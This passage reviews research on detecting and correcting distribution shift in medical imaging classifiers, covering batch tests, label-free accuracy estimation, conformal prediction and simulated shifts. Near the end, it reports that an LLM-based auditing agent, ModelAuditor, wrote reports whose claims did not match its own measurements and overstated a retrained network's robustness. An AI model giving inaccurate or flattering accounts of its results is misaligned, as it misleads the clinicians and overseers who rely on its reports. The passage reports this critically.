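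All the tests had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and with 1,000 training images the classifier-based test flagged the all-female batch no more often than that. With 30,000 training images from each distribution, it detected 79% of such batches. The source patients were 60% women, so if software could read sex without error, the share of women in a batch of 20 women would be about 3.7 standard errors above the expected share. The number of images an auditor needs can depend more on how clearly the representation captures a difference than on how large the difference is.

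These shifts are also extreme, since a real hospital rarely sees only one kind of patient. Detection rates fell when Koch and colleagues only increased the share of lower-quality images. When the target images were too poor to interpret, and the source had no such images, the classifier-based test detected the shift with only 100 training images and about 50 test images from each distribution. Batch tests are therefore most sensitive to the changes that a single-image score is also most likely to catch.

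Large batches also take time to collect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. They combined the classifier's outputs with features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. With 500 images, the p-value stayed at or above 0.1 for every increase in the share of men that they tried. With 4,000 images, the p-value fell below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%. They note that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

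### An encoder trained on photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues asked which features make a batch test sensitive. They used two collections of chest X-rays, mammograms from six scanners, and retinal images from three countries. They created each shift by resampling, for example by drawing more images from one scanner, and repeated every test on 200 random draws. They compared the output test with MMD on features from several encoders, most of which shared the same design, ResNet-50:

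| Encoder | What its training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Nothing |
| Diagnostic classifier | Telling diagnoses apart |
| Supervised ImageNet | Naming the object in a photograph |
| Self-supervised ImageNet | Matching two altered copies of the same photograph |
| Self-supervised medical | Matching two altered copies of the same medical image |

The output test was best at detecting prevalence shifts, as expected, since a change in how common a disease is directly changes how often the classifier predicts it. MMD was better at detecting changes in scanner or patient mix. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected about 25% of acquisition shifts, while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except the one with random weights. On chest X-rays, the output test detected changes in the share of women less than 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

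The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle changes. In one of the chest X-ray collections, the supervised ImageNet encoder missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%. The self-supervised ImageNet encoder detected such shifts well. Roschewitz and colleagues report that, with 1,000 images from the other collection, PadChest, it always detected a fall in the share of women from 51% to 25% and a fall in the share of images from one scanner from 42% to 25%. In some tests it outperformed the encoder trained on medical images of the same type.

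An encoder trained only on photographs detected small changes in X-rays without retraining, which is the strongest evidence for using natural-image features in a medical audit.

The training objective is the likeliest reason why one ImageNet encoder succeeded where the other failed. As Li and colleagues argued about out-of-distribution scores, a network trained on labels need not keep details that don't help to predict them. Self-supervised training uses no labels. The method in this experiment, SimCLR, makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. For copies with features z_i and z_j, it minimises

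−log [exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ)]

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every other copy in the training batch. The loss is small only if each copy is much more similar to its partner than to copies of other images. The network therefore has to keep details that distinguish one image from another, including many that are useless for naming objects. In a chest X-ray, such details might reflect the shape of the body or the scanner's noise.

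SimCLR trains the network to ignore random alterations to its training images. If those alterations include changes in brightness, the shift may be hard to detect when a new machine only makes images brighter.

The encoder may also explain why detecting a change in the share of men took so many more images in the Canadian study. An autoencoder's features are trained to reconstruct the image, so they may capture little of the subtle differences between patients. But the two studies used different patients and different reference sets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

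Because the test on outputs and the test on self-supervised features detect different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them by running both and dividing the significance level by the total number of p-values. On PadChest with 1,000 images, the average detection rate over the three kinds of shift was 60% for outputs alone, 88% for self-supervised ImageNet features, and close to 100% for the combination.

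The false alarm rate stayed near 5% except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher for the output test and the combination. The researchers attribute this to small batches and rare classes. Another possible cause is that each exam contributes four images of the same woman, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent images. The researchers shuffled whole exams in the MMD test to avoid this problem.

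### Has the disease become more common, or do the images look different?

A hospital can often correct for prevalence shift by adjusting the classifier's probabilities, but the same correction can make the probabilities worse if the scanner has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore try to identify the kind of shift. They use "covariate shift" for any change in how images look, whether it comes from the scanner or the patients. Once the combined test has detected a shift, the procedure is:

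1. Estimate how common each diagnosis is at the target from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the labelled source images to match that estimate.
3. Compare the features of the resampled source images with those of the target images. If the difference is no longer significant, report prevalence shift only.
4. Otherwise, compare the outputs. If they differed significantly before resampling but don't afterwards, report both kinds of shift. In all other cases, report covariate shift only.

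The first step looks for weights w_i, the ratio of each diagnosis's frequency at the target to its frequency at the source. Let p(i|x) be the classifier's probability of diagnosis i for image x. If images of each diagnosis look the same at both hospitals and the classifier is well calibrated at the source, the correct weights satisfy

P_source(i) = mean over target images of p(i|x) / Σ_j w_j p(j|x)

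Suppose half of the source patients are sick, and a shadow appears in 90% of sick and 10% of healthy patients. The classifier gives images with a shadow a 90% probability of disease and all others a 10% probability. At the new hospital, 26% of images show the shadow. The equation gives weights of 0.4 for sick and 1.6 for healthy patients, so the estimated prevalence is 20%. This is right if the shadow still appears in 90% of sick and 10% of healthy patients, since 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

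But a new scanner could produce the same 26% by hiding about half of the shadows while half of the patients are still sick. The estimated prevalence would again be 20%, and the resampled source images would again show the shadow 26% of the time. If the features recorded only the shadow, the procedure would report only prevalence shift. The hospital would then lower its probabilities of disease even though the prevalence had not changed. The procedure can avoid this mistake only if the features contain some other trace of the new scanner.

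With 500 test images, or 250 exams for mammograms, Roschewitz and colleagues identified prevalence shifts correctly 91% of the time on average, covariate shifts 87% of the time, and mixtures of the two 75% of the time. These are good results for a method that uses no target labels. However, every test batch came from the same collection as its reference set, so the rates may differ at a hospital outside those collections. The procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient. It also can't detect when two hospitals label the same images differently, because the images contain no sign of it.

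### Significant but harmless

As in the earlier example with devices A and B, a change in proportions can alter overall accuracy even if accuracy within each group stays the same. The effect of the fall from 50% to 30% women depends on who the classifier is better at diagnosing:

| Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
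| 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 82.5% | 87.5% |

With 100 images, z is −4 in all three cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's expected loss too far above the source level. By that definition, only the shift in the second row could be harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in standard datasets. Their tests detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another collection, of objects seen from all sides, the tests detected a difference in viewing angle between the source and target images, but the classifier was no less accurate.

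They suggest having an expert label the images that the hospital-recognising network scores as most typical of the target, then checking the diagnostic classifier's accuracy on them. This can reveal a serious problem using only a few labels. But the selected images are the least like the source, so accuracy on them may be well below accuracy on the whole batch.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examines two public chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 activations in the last hidden layer. The final layer multiplies these by a matrix of weights to produce 18 outputs, only 11 of which are active, so the activations can move in 1,013 independent directions without changing any output. The team moved the activations along one such direction, by three distances in each classifier. A test on the activations detected the shift all six times, a test on the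 outputs never did, and every diagnosis stayed the same.

The team also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature test flagged 97% of the alterations, and the output test flagged 52%. The team then used each signal to predict how much harm an alteration did, and the best signal depended on how they measured harm. For increases in the error of the predicted probabilities, the change in the average predicted probability worked best, and neither feature signal beat a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. For losses in AUROC, MMD on the features ranked first. Both classifiers performed below the minimum the team had set in advance, so the rankings may differ for better classifiers.

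A stable average can also hide an important change. Kore and colleagues detected the arrival of COVID-19 in their X-rays, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed. When they increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual diseases changed more.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to build an alarm that ignores harmless shifts, for models that classify rows of a table. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled source cases. The alarm goes off if this is unusually easy. Across 14 datasets, it offered the best balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. Their proof that the method works covers only very large shifts, and the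 condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

### A non-significant test does not show that two hospitals are alike

An auditor who wants to apply source results to new patients needs evidence that the two groups are similar, and a non-significant batch test alone doesn't provide it. The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the batch. In the first example, a batch of 20 images gave a non-significant result even though the share of women had fallen by 20 points. With 40,000 images, a fall from 50% to 49% would give a z of −4, the same as a fall from 50% to 30% with 100 images.

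The procedure for identifying shifts has this weakness too. It reports prevalence shift only when the features no longer differ significantly after resampling. With a small batch, that can happen because the test has too little power to detect the change from a new scanner.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, recommend reversing the hypotheses. For a measure of difference D and a margin θ chosen in advance, the auditor assumes that the hospitals differ and looks for evidence against it:

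H₀: D ≥ θ, against H₁: D < θ

Suppose the auditor would accept a difference of up to ten percentage points in the share of women, and the new batch is exactly 50% women. With 100 images, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, so the auditor can conclude at the 5% level that the difference is smaller than ten points. With 20 images, the interval runs from about 32% to 68%, so the auditor cannot tell whether the difference is smaller than ten points.

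Liu and Gandy extend this idea from a single share to whole distributions, using MMD to measure the difference. One version of their test uses a normal approximation and can give false findings of equivalence too often when the margin is small. Another uses resampling, which controls this error better but needs a larger batch for a conclusive result.

The auditor still has to choose the margin, and a value of MMD has no obvious clinical meaning. MMD can bound the change in accuracy, but only under strong conditions: the classifier's error rate must depend on the image's features in the same way at both hospitals and vary smoothly with them. If B measures the size and roughness of that dependence, the two error rates differ by at most B × MMD. In the example where the classifier errs on 5% of women and 30% of men, B is √(0.05² + 0.30²), or 0.304, and MMD is √0.08, or 0.283. The bound is therefore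 8.6 percentage points, compared with an actual difference of 5.

For images, B can be very large because a classifier may be right about one image and wrong about another that looks almost the same. Liu and Gandy propose setting the margin to the smallest difference that a test of the available size could reliably establish. This makes the test workable, but it does not show whether a difference of that size would change any diagnoses.

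## Can accuracy at the new hospital be estimated without labels?

A batch test can show that a new hospital's images differ from the old ones, but not how many diagnoses will be wrong. Some methods estimate that number from the classifier's confidence scores on unlabelled local images.

### Turning confidence into accuracy

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested three of these estimators on chest X-rays. Each depends on a different assumption about confidence at the target:

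| Estimator | Estimated target accuracy | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence on target images | Mean confidence equals accuracy at the target, as it does for a well-calibrated classifier |
| Difference of confidences | Source accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence | Accuracy falls by as much as mean confidence |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of target images above a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of source images above it equals source accuracy | The share above the same threshold still equals accuracy |

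A classifier might have 90% accuracy and 94% mean confidence on the source test set, with 90% of all test images above a confidence of 0.70. At the new hospital, its mean confidence is 88%, and 80% of images are above 0.70. The estimated accuracy there is then 88% using average confidence, 84% using the difference of confidences, and 80% using thresholded confidence. The unlabelled images alone can't show which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

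The last two estimators correct for overconfidence that the developers could already measure at the source, but they cannot be relied on to correct for any that first appears at the target. In the skin-lesion study, the gap between confidence and accuracy more than tripled on the smartphone photographs.

### Estimating sensitivity as well

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when the disease is rare. If 5% of patients have the disease, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is 95% accurate. Flühmann and colleagues therefore extended the last two estimators to the full confusion matrix, which counts true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN).

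They apply the estimator separately to the n₊ images that the classifier calls positive and the n₋ images that it calls negative. The positive group gives an estimate of the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. The negative group gives the negative predictive value (NPV). The four counts follow:

TP = n₊ × PPV, FP = n₊ − TP

TN = n₋ × NPV, FN = n₋ − TN

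If a classifier returns 200 positive and 800 negative results, a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 95% imply 160 true positives and 40 false negatives. Estimated sensitivity is then 160/200, or 80%. If the NPV were 97% instead, there would be 24 false negatives, and estimated sensitivity would be 87%. A two-point error in the NPV thus changes the estimate by seven points. The estimator's assumption also has to hold within each group, not just across all images.

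For the real shifts, the team trained networks on each of three public X-ray collections, two American and one Spanish, to detect three conditions, and tested every network on the other two. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. "Simple" means the original formula with the measure of interest in place of accuracy.

| Estimator | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
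|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| Thresholded, simple | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| Thresholded, confusion matrix | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Difference, simple | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Difference, confusion matrix | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Thresholding with the confusion matrix did best on every measure here except AUROC. Flühmann and colleagues call their confusion-matrix estimates reliable, which is fair for accuracy and specificity but too generous for sensitivity, where the average error of 10.5 points could hide one more missed cancer in every ten. On new images from the training collection, the errors were 0.4 points for accuracy and 4.0 for sensitivity, so an auditor who checked the estimator there would overestimate how well it works at the new hospital.

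### Where the estimates break down

The team then simulated two shifts for networks that detect pleural effusion. In the first, they added white bars to the X-rays as a shortcut. In training, 80% of images fitted the pattern of bars with effusion and no bars without it. As the team reduced this share in the test images, the networks got worse and the estimates fell, but not far enough. When more than 80% of test images fitted the pattern, the estimates were too low.

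In the second simulation, Flühmann and colleagues varied the prevalence of effusion from 5% to 95%. The estimates were close to the true values at the original prevalence of 38% and became less accurate as prevalence rose or fell. The simple versions worked well for measures that do not depend on prevalence, such as sensitivity. The confusion-matrix versions did better for PPV but still had large errors. To choose between them, an auditor would need to know what kind of shift had occurred, and Flühmann and colleagues recommend using the estimators together with methods that detect and identify shifts.

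The earlier shadow example shows why a change in prevalence is a problem. When the disease becomes rare, far fewer positive results are correct, but the classifier's mean confidence in them is still 90%.

Separate corrections for each diagnosis might help. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) argue that classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can make these errors worse. They tested class-specific corrections on seven outside collections of skin lesions and on two sets of corrupted everyday photographs. For their best single estimator, which rescales the confidences and then applies a threshold, the corrections reduced the average error in estimated accuracy across the three tasks from 4.45 to 2.93 points. When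 a test set of photographs contained only the two rarest classes, however, the corrections reduced the average error only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Flühmann and colleagues also tried class-specific rescaling with average confidence. It improved calibration but did not consistently improve the accuracy estimates.

### Changed images or falling confidence?

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examines which unlabelled signal better indicates a real loss of performance. Guan and Zhou used PathGen-CLIP, a model that matches tissue images to written descriptions, to detect tumours in images from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same scanner type served as the reference. The other two, each with a different scanner, served as the new hospitals. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital,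 half of them showing tumour.

| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, relative to ordinary variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The images had changed greatly at both hospitals, and by one measure more at the hospital where the model did slightly better. Only the confidence index distinguished the harmful change from the harmless one. With p as the predicted probability of tumour, it is

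index = 2 × mean |p − 0.5|

For two classes, this equals twice the mean confidence minus one, so the fall at Site 4 corresponds to a drop in mean confidence of only about three percentage points. The difference-of-confidences estimator would have predicted a three-point loss of accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with such a large loss of AUROC. Confidence changed in the right direction, but the size of the change was a poor guide to the size of the problem.

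The result is less certain than the 20 batches per hospital make it seem, because it comes from only two hospitals and one model. A classifier can also become more confident when it is wrong, as the surgical classifier did when it mistook robotic instruments for graspers.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction doesn't estimate accuracy. It is a way of building prediction sets, the lists of candidate diagnoses mentioned earlier, so that their coverage reaches a chosen rate, such as 90%. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard procedure:

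1. Take n labelled calibration cases that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, for instance one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and list those at or below the threshold.

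With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. The image with probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% would get a list of two diagnoses.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this requirement. If the cases are exchangeable, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated or useless, although a bad classifier produces longer lists.

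But the 90% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over possible calibration sets, and coverage with a particular small set can be well below 90%. With ten cases, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and the chance that true coverage is below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, about 20%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) reports 19% in an experiment with small calibration sets of colon tissue images.

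It also averages over patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), the lists for skin lesions met the coverage target overall, but exceeded it for naevi and fell below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

Averages of this kind change when the mix of patients changes. Suppose that the lists contain the true diagnosis for 92% of images from device A and 52% of images from device B. At the original hospital, 95% of images come from A, so coverage is

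0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.90

At a hospital where only 20% come from A, it is

0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.52 = 0.60

The lists are no worse on either device. The guarantee covered only the original mix.

### Weighting the calibration cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction based on the importance weights described earlier. Each calibration case counts in proportion to w, how common images like it are at the target relative to the source. The threshold q is the smallest score for which

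Σ w_i over cases with s_i ≤ q is at least (1 − α) × (Σ w_i + w_new)

where w_new is the weight of the new image. In the example, the weights are again about 0.21 for device A and 16 for device B. The threshold rises until the lists cover, say, 98% of images from A and 88% from B, because 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.88 is 0.90. The lists get longer, and the few calibration cases from B largely determine how long.

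This restores the guarantee if the weights are right, the same image warrants the same diagnosis at both hospitals, and every kind of image from the new hospital occurs in the calibration data. If 30% of the new hospital's images come from device C, which the old hospital never used, their weight is 0.30 divided by zero. Treating that weight as infinite makes the threshold infinite too, so every image from C gets a list of all possible diagnoses, which is certain to contain the right one but is useless to a doctor. Ignoring C and aiming for 90% coverage on devices A and B guarantees only 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%, overall.

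Weights are hard to estimate even without a device C, because an auditor usually has to learn them from the images. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) warn in *KMM-CP* that the estimates become unstable when the two populations overlap little. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) identifies a related failure in which the usual methods overestimate the weight of images that are common in the target but rare or absent in the calibration data. As a remedy, it caps the weights.

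*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise which known group an image belongs to and adjusts the threshold accordingly, without using individual weights. The method could adapt to a new mix of A and B, but device C is not a mixture of known groups.

### Prediction sets on medical images

Hasan and colleagues calibrated lists on one collection of Indian retinal photographs, APTOS, and tested them on another, IDRiD. Severe retinopathy made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of IDRiD. These are the results for EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with a target of 90%:

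| Type of list | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage of severe cases, IDRiD | Average length, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| Adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Adjacent grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

The adaptive method adds grades in order of probability until their combined probability is high enough. The third method adds only neighbouring grades, so it cannot list "mild" and "severe" without "moderate". It helped with severe cases partly because any list that includes the grades on either side of "severe" must also include "severe". Coverage of the most advanced grade, at the end of the scale, did not improve. IDRiD had only 84 severe cases, but the fall in their coverage to 30% is far too large to be explained by the sample size.

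The problem also occurred outside India. On Messidor-2, another retinal collection, adaptive lists from a transformer covered 63.2% of cases, compared with 92.0% on APTOS. The fall in the skin-lesion study was much smaller, at about six points on smartphone photographs.

These collections differ in patients and labels as well as cameras. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested the effect of the scanner alone by digitising the same 449 prostate biopsy slides on two machines. The guarantee on the prediction sets' error rate held for the scanner that had supplied the training images, but on the other scanner the error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every level the team tried.

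Prediction sets can still be useful when the guarantee fails. On 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, Olsson and colleagues allowed an error rate of 0.1% and got 1.7%, or three errors. The system without prediction sets made 44. But the sets achieved this by leaving 80% of the biopsies undecided, for a pathologist to read.

These studies contain less evidence for weighting. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a non-imaging study of pancreatic tumours, weighted and unweighted sets both covered 84.7% of cases in a new cohort, below the 95% target.

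Recalibrating on labelled local cases works much better. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below target on tissue images from two new hospitals and returned to target after they recalibrated on 1,000 of those images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports coverage of 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80% after recalibration on 1,000 outside blood-cell images.

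The lists of possible diagnoses may then become too long to help. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one network's coverage at a new site rose from 75.4% to 95.4% after recalibration on a labelled tenth of the local scans, but the share of scans given only one possible diagnosis fell from 94.8% to 20.7%.

### Realigning the scores after a scanner change

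A hospital could also try to undo the effect of a new scanner. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, designed Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA) for classifiers that still rank patients well but give systematically higher or lower scores on the new machine. It has three steps:

1. Collect the classifier's scores for reference images from the old scanner and for unlabelled images from the new one.
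2. For each scanner, compute F(s), the share of images with a score of s or less.
3. Replace every new score with the old-scanner score that has the same position in its distribution.

In symbols,

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

If 5% of images from the old scanner score above 0.6 and 5% from the new scanner score above 0.8, a score of 0.8 on the new scanner becomes 0.6. The AUROC does not change because the patients stay in the same order.

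The team trained a network on mammograms and set its threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 exams from a Hologic scanner. They then tested it on exams from three other makes of scanner. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

| Scanner | Youden's index before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

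UPA largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three scanners. Judging by the index, it greatly reduced total errors only on the Giotto machine. On the other two, it replaced one kind of error with the other, which still matters to a screening service that has chosen its threshold carefully.

UPA worked with as few as 250 unlabelled exams from the new scanner. When a simulated software update sharpened the images, UPA adapted quickly by using exams from the previous two weeks, so it might have helped with the real mammography upgrade described earlier.

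UPA assumes that prevalence is roughly the same on both scanners. At a service where 2% of women have cancer, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.4% of women. At a clinic where 20% have cancer, it would flag 24%, even with the same scanner. UPA would correct this increase as if the scanner had caused it, bringing the share flagged back to 11.4%. Even if every woman still flagged had cancer, sensitivity would be only 57% (11.4/20).

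Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the reference images to match the new prevalence, if the hospital knows it. If the cause of a shift is unclear, they advise against automatic correction without further investigation.

The other assumption is that the AUROC stays the same after the change. Later studies suggest this varies a great deal. Google's mammography system kept its AUROC but recalled too many women, which is the kind of problem UPA addresses. The breast-mass classifier's AUROC for margins fell sharply at Emory, and no adjustment that keeps the order of the scores could have fixed this.

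The pathology study gives a closer comparison, because Roschewitz and colleagues had tested UPA on the same hospitals. Their network separated tumour from normal tissue well at Site 4, with a Youden's index of 0.868 before alignment and 0.864 after. PathGen-CLIP's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the same site. Unlike PathGen-CLIP, their network had been trained on images from the reference hospitals, which may explain the difference. Either way, an auditor cannot infer from one classifier's success on a scanner that UPA will work for another classifier.

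### Same images, different diagnoses

The limit on learning from unlabelled images also applies to all these methods. If two hospitals have identical images but different correct diagnoses, each method must produce the same accuracy estimate for both.

The shadow example from the batch tests produces such a pair. The classifier is 90% confident about every image, and the new hospital may have either fewer sick patients or a scanner that hides about half of the shadows:

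| | Fewer sick patients | Hidden shadows |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a shadow | 26% | 26% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 71% |
| Actual sensitivity | 90% | 47% |

Average confidence is exactly right in the first case and 19 points too high in the second. No estimator could be right in both, because any single figure would be wrong by at least 9.6 points in one of them. Adjusting for prevalence would lower the probabilities of disease and UPA would raise them, so each correction would help in one case and do harm in the other.

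Other signs of a new scanner might show which explanation is right, but they can't show whether the two hospitals label lesions differently. If the new hospital's pathologists call a borderline lesion cancer and the old hospital's did not, the images, confidences and prediction sets are the same under either definition, and only the number of errors changes.

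## How much labelled local evidence is needed?

Labelling local images takes doctors' time, so auditors have instead tried altering labelled source images to resemble the new hospital's and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy drops.

The simplest alterations apply a formula to every pixel. If x is a pixel's brightness and m is the average brightness of the image,

contrast: x′ = m + c(x − m)

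noise: x′ = x + σε

where ε is a new random number for each pixel. With m = 0.5 and c = 0.5, pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.35 and 0.65, so the image looks flatter. For a stained tissue slide, the auditor can estimate how much of each dye a pixel contains, change the dyes' colours, and recombine them. Altering anatomy requires a network that generates images.

The original and altered images show the same patients, so a different patient mix cannot explain a loss of accuracy. But the altered image must still show enough to support the original diagnosis. Heavy blur can erase a small lesion that even a perfect reader would then miss.

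### An agent that chooses the alterations

Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated such tests with a program called ModelAuditor, which runs on a language model:

1. The user supplies a classifier and some labelled images from the familiar setting, and answers questions about the clinic that will use it.
2. One copy of the language model proposes performance measures and another criticises them until they agree.
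3. They choose alterations in the same way from a list of 22, including changes in brightness, zoom, blur and image compression.
4. The program alters a sample of the images and measures the classifier's performance on them.
5. The language model writes a report and recommends alterations to add to the training images.

An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 cents. The paper mentions mixing stains as an example, but the list supplied to the agent contains only general colour changes.

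In one audit, modest changes in brightness lowered a melanoma classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to the auditing program's report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas in a typical clinic. At a sensitivity of 0.47, it would miss more than half, so users should check the program's explanations against its measurements.

Kuhn and Buettner then tested the recommendations on real shifts. They trained four networks for each of three tasks, either with no alterations, with a generic set designed for photographs, or with ModelAuditor's. These are the averages over the four networks, in per cent:

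| Task and measure | Familiar images, no alterations | New images, no alterations | New images, generic | New images, ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread in tissue, balanced accuracy | 98.8 | 86.1 | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 78.1 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | – | 78.5 | 73.0 | 80.9 |

The paper's abstract reports a recovery of 15–25% of the performance lost under real shift. That range seems to combine an accuracy gain of "up to 15%" on tissue with an improvement of up to 25% on skin lesions in the Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities. The largest accuracy gain on tissue was 14.7 percentage points, or 60% of what that network had lost, and the average recovery across networks on tissue was also about 60%. The advantage over generic alterations was clear for skin lesions but tiny for X-rays.

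These results support using simulated shifts to improve a classifier, but give much less support for using them to predict its accuracy. After the team retrained one of the tissue networks, a fresh copy of ModelAuditor audited it and reported that it could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". At the real new hospital, the network's balanced accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 98.1% on familiar tissue, so its average error rate was about six times as high. Kuhn and Buettner treat the audit as confirmed because the network had improved, but a hospital relying on the report would have expected much better performance. They acknowledge that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive and that classifiers still need monitoring in use.

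### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, changed the medical content of chest X-rays using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was trained on 487,680 X-rays. The auditor marks one region to edit and another to keep, and describes the desired result in words. The description applies only inside the edit region. After every step, the program restores the region to keep, while the rest of the image can adjust so that no edges show.

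The keep region is necessary because image generators learn shortcuts too. When the team used an earlier editing method to remove a collapsed lung from an image, it also removed the chest drain.

The team tested classifiers that had learned from biased data and comparison classifiers trained on more suitable data. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images, followed by accuracy on the edited ones:

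| Edit | Biased classifier | Comparison classifier |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed, traces of the hospital kept | 99.1% / 5.5% | 74.4% / 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept | 93.3% / 17.9% | 93.7% / 81.7% |

The biased classifiers evidently relied on the hospital and the drain, because if poor editing had caused their failures, the comparison classifiers should have failed about as badly. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, and editing supplied more than 600 others. But every edited image in these two experiments is free of the disease in question, so the experiments test only for false alarms, and a classifier that never diagnosed disease would score 100%.

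Editing also has limits that better image quality would not remove. An analyst has to suspect the drain before testing for it. Pérez-García and colleagues also tested programs that outline the lungs, and could not include enlarged hearts because the correct outline would have changed with the edit. The table applies these limits to the five kinds of shift:

| Shift | What simulation can test | What it leaves unknown |
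|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Known changes, such as brightness or sharpness | The effect of a machine whose processing nobody has described |
| Population | Devices and illnesses that the generator can draw | Anatomy and illnesses that it has not learned |
| Manifestation | A familiar sign without its usual companion | Forms of the disease absent from its training images |
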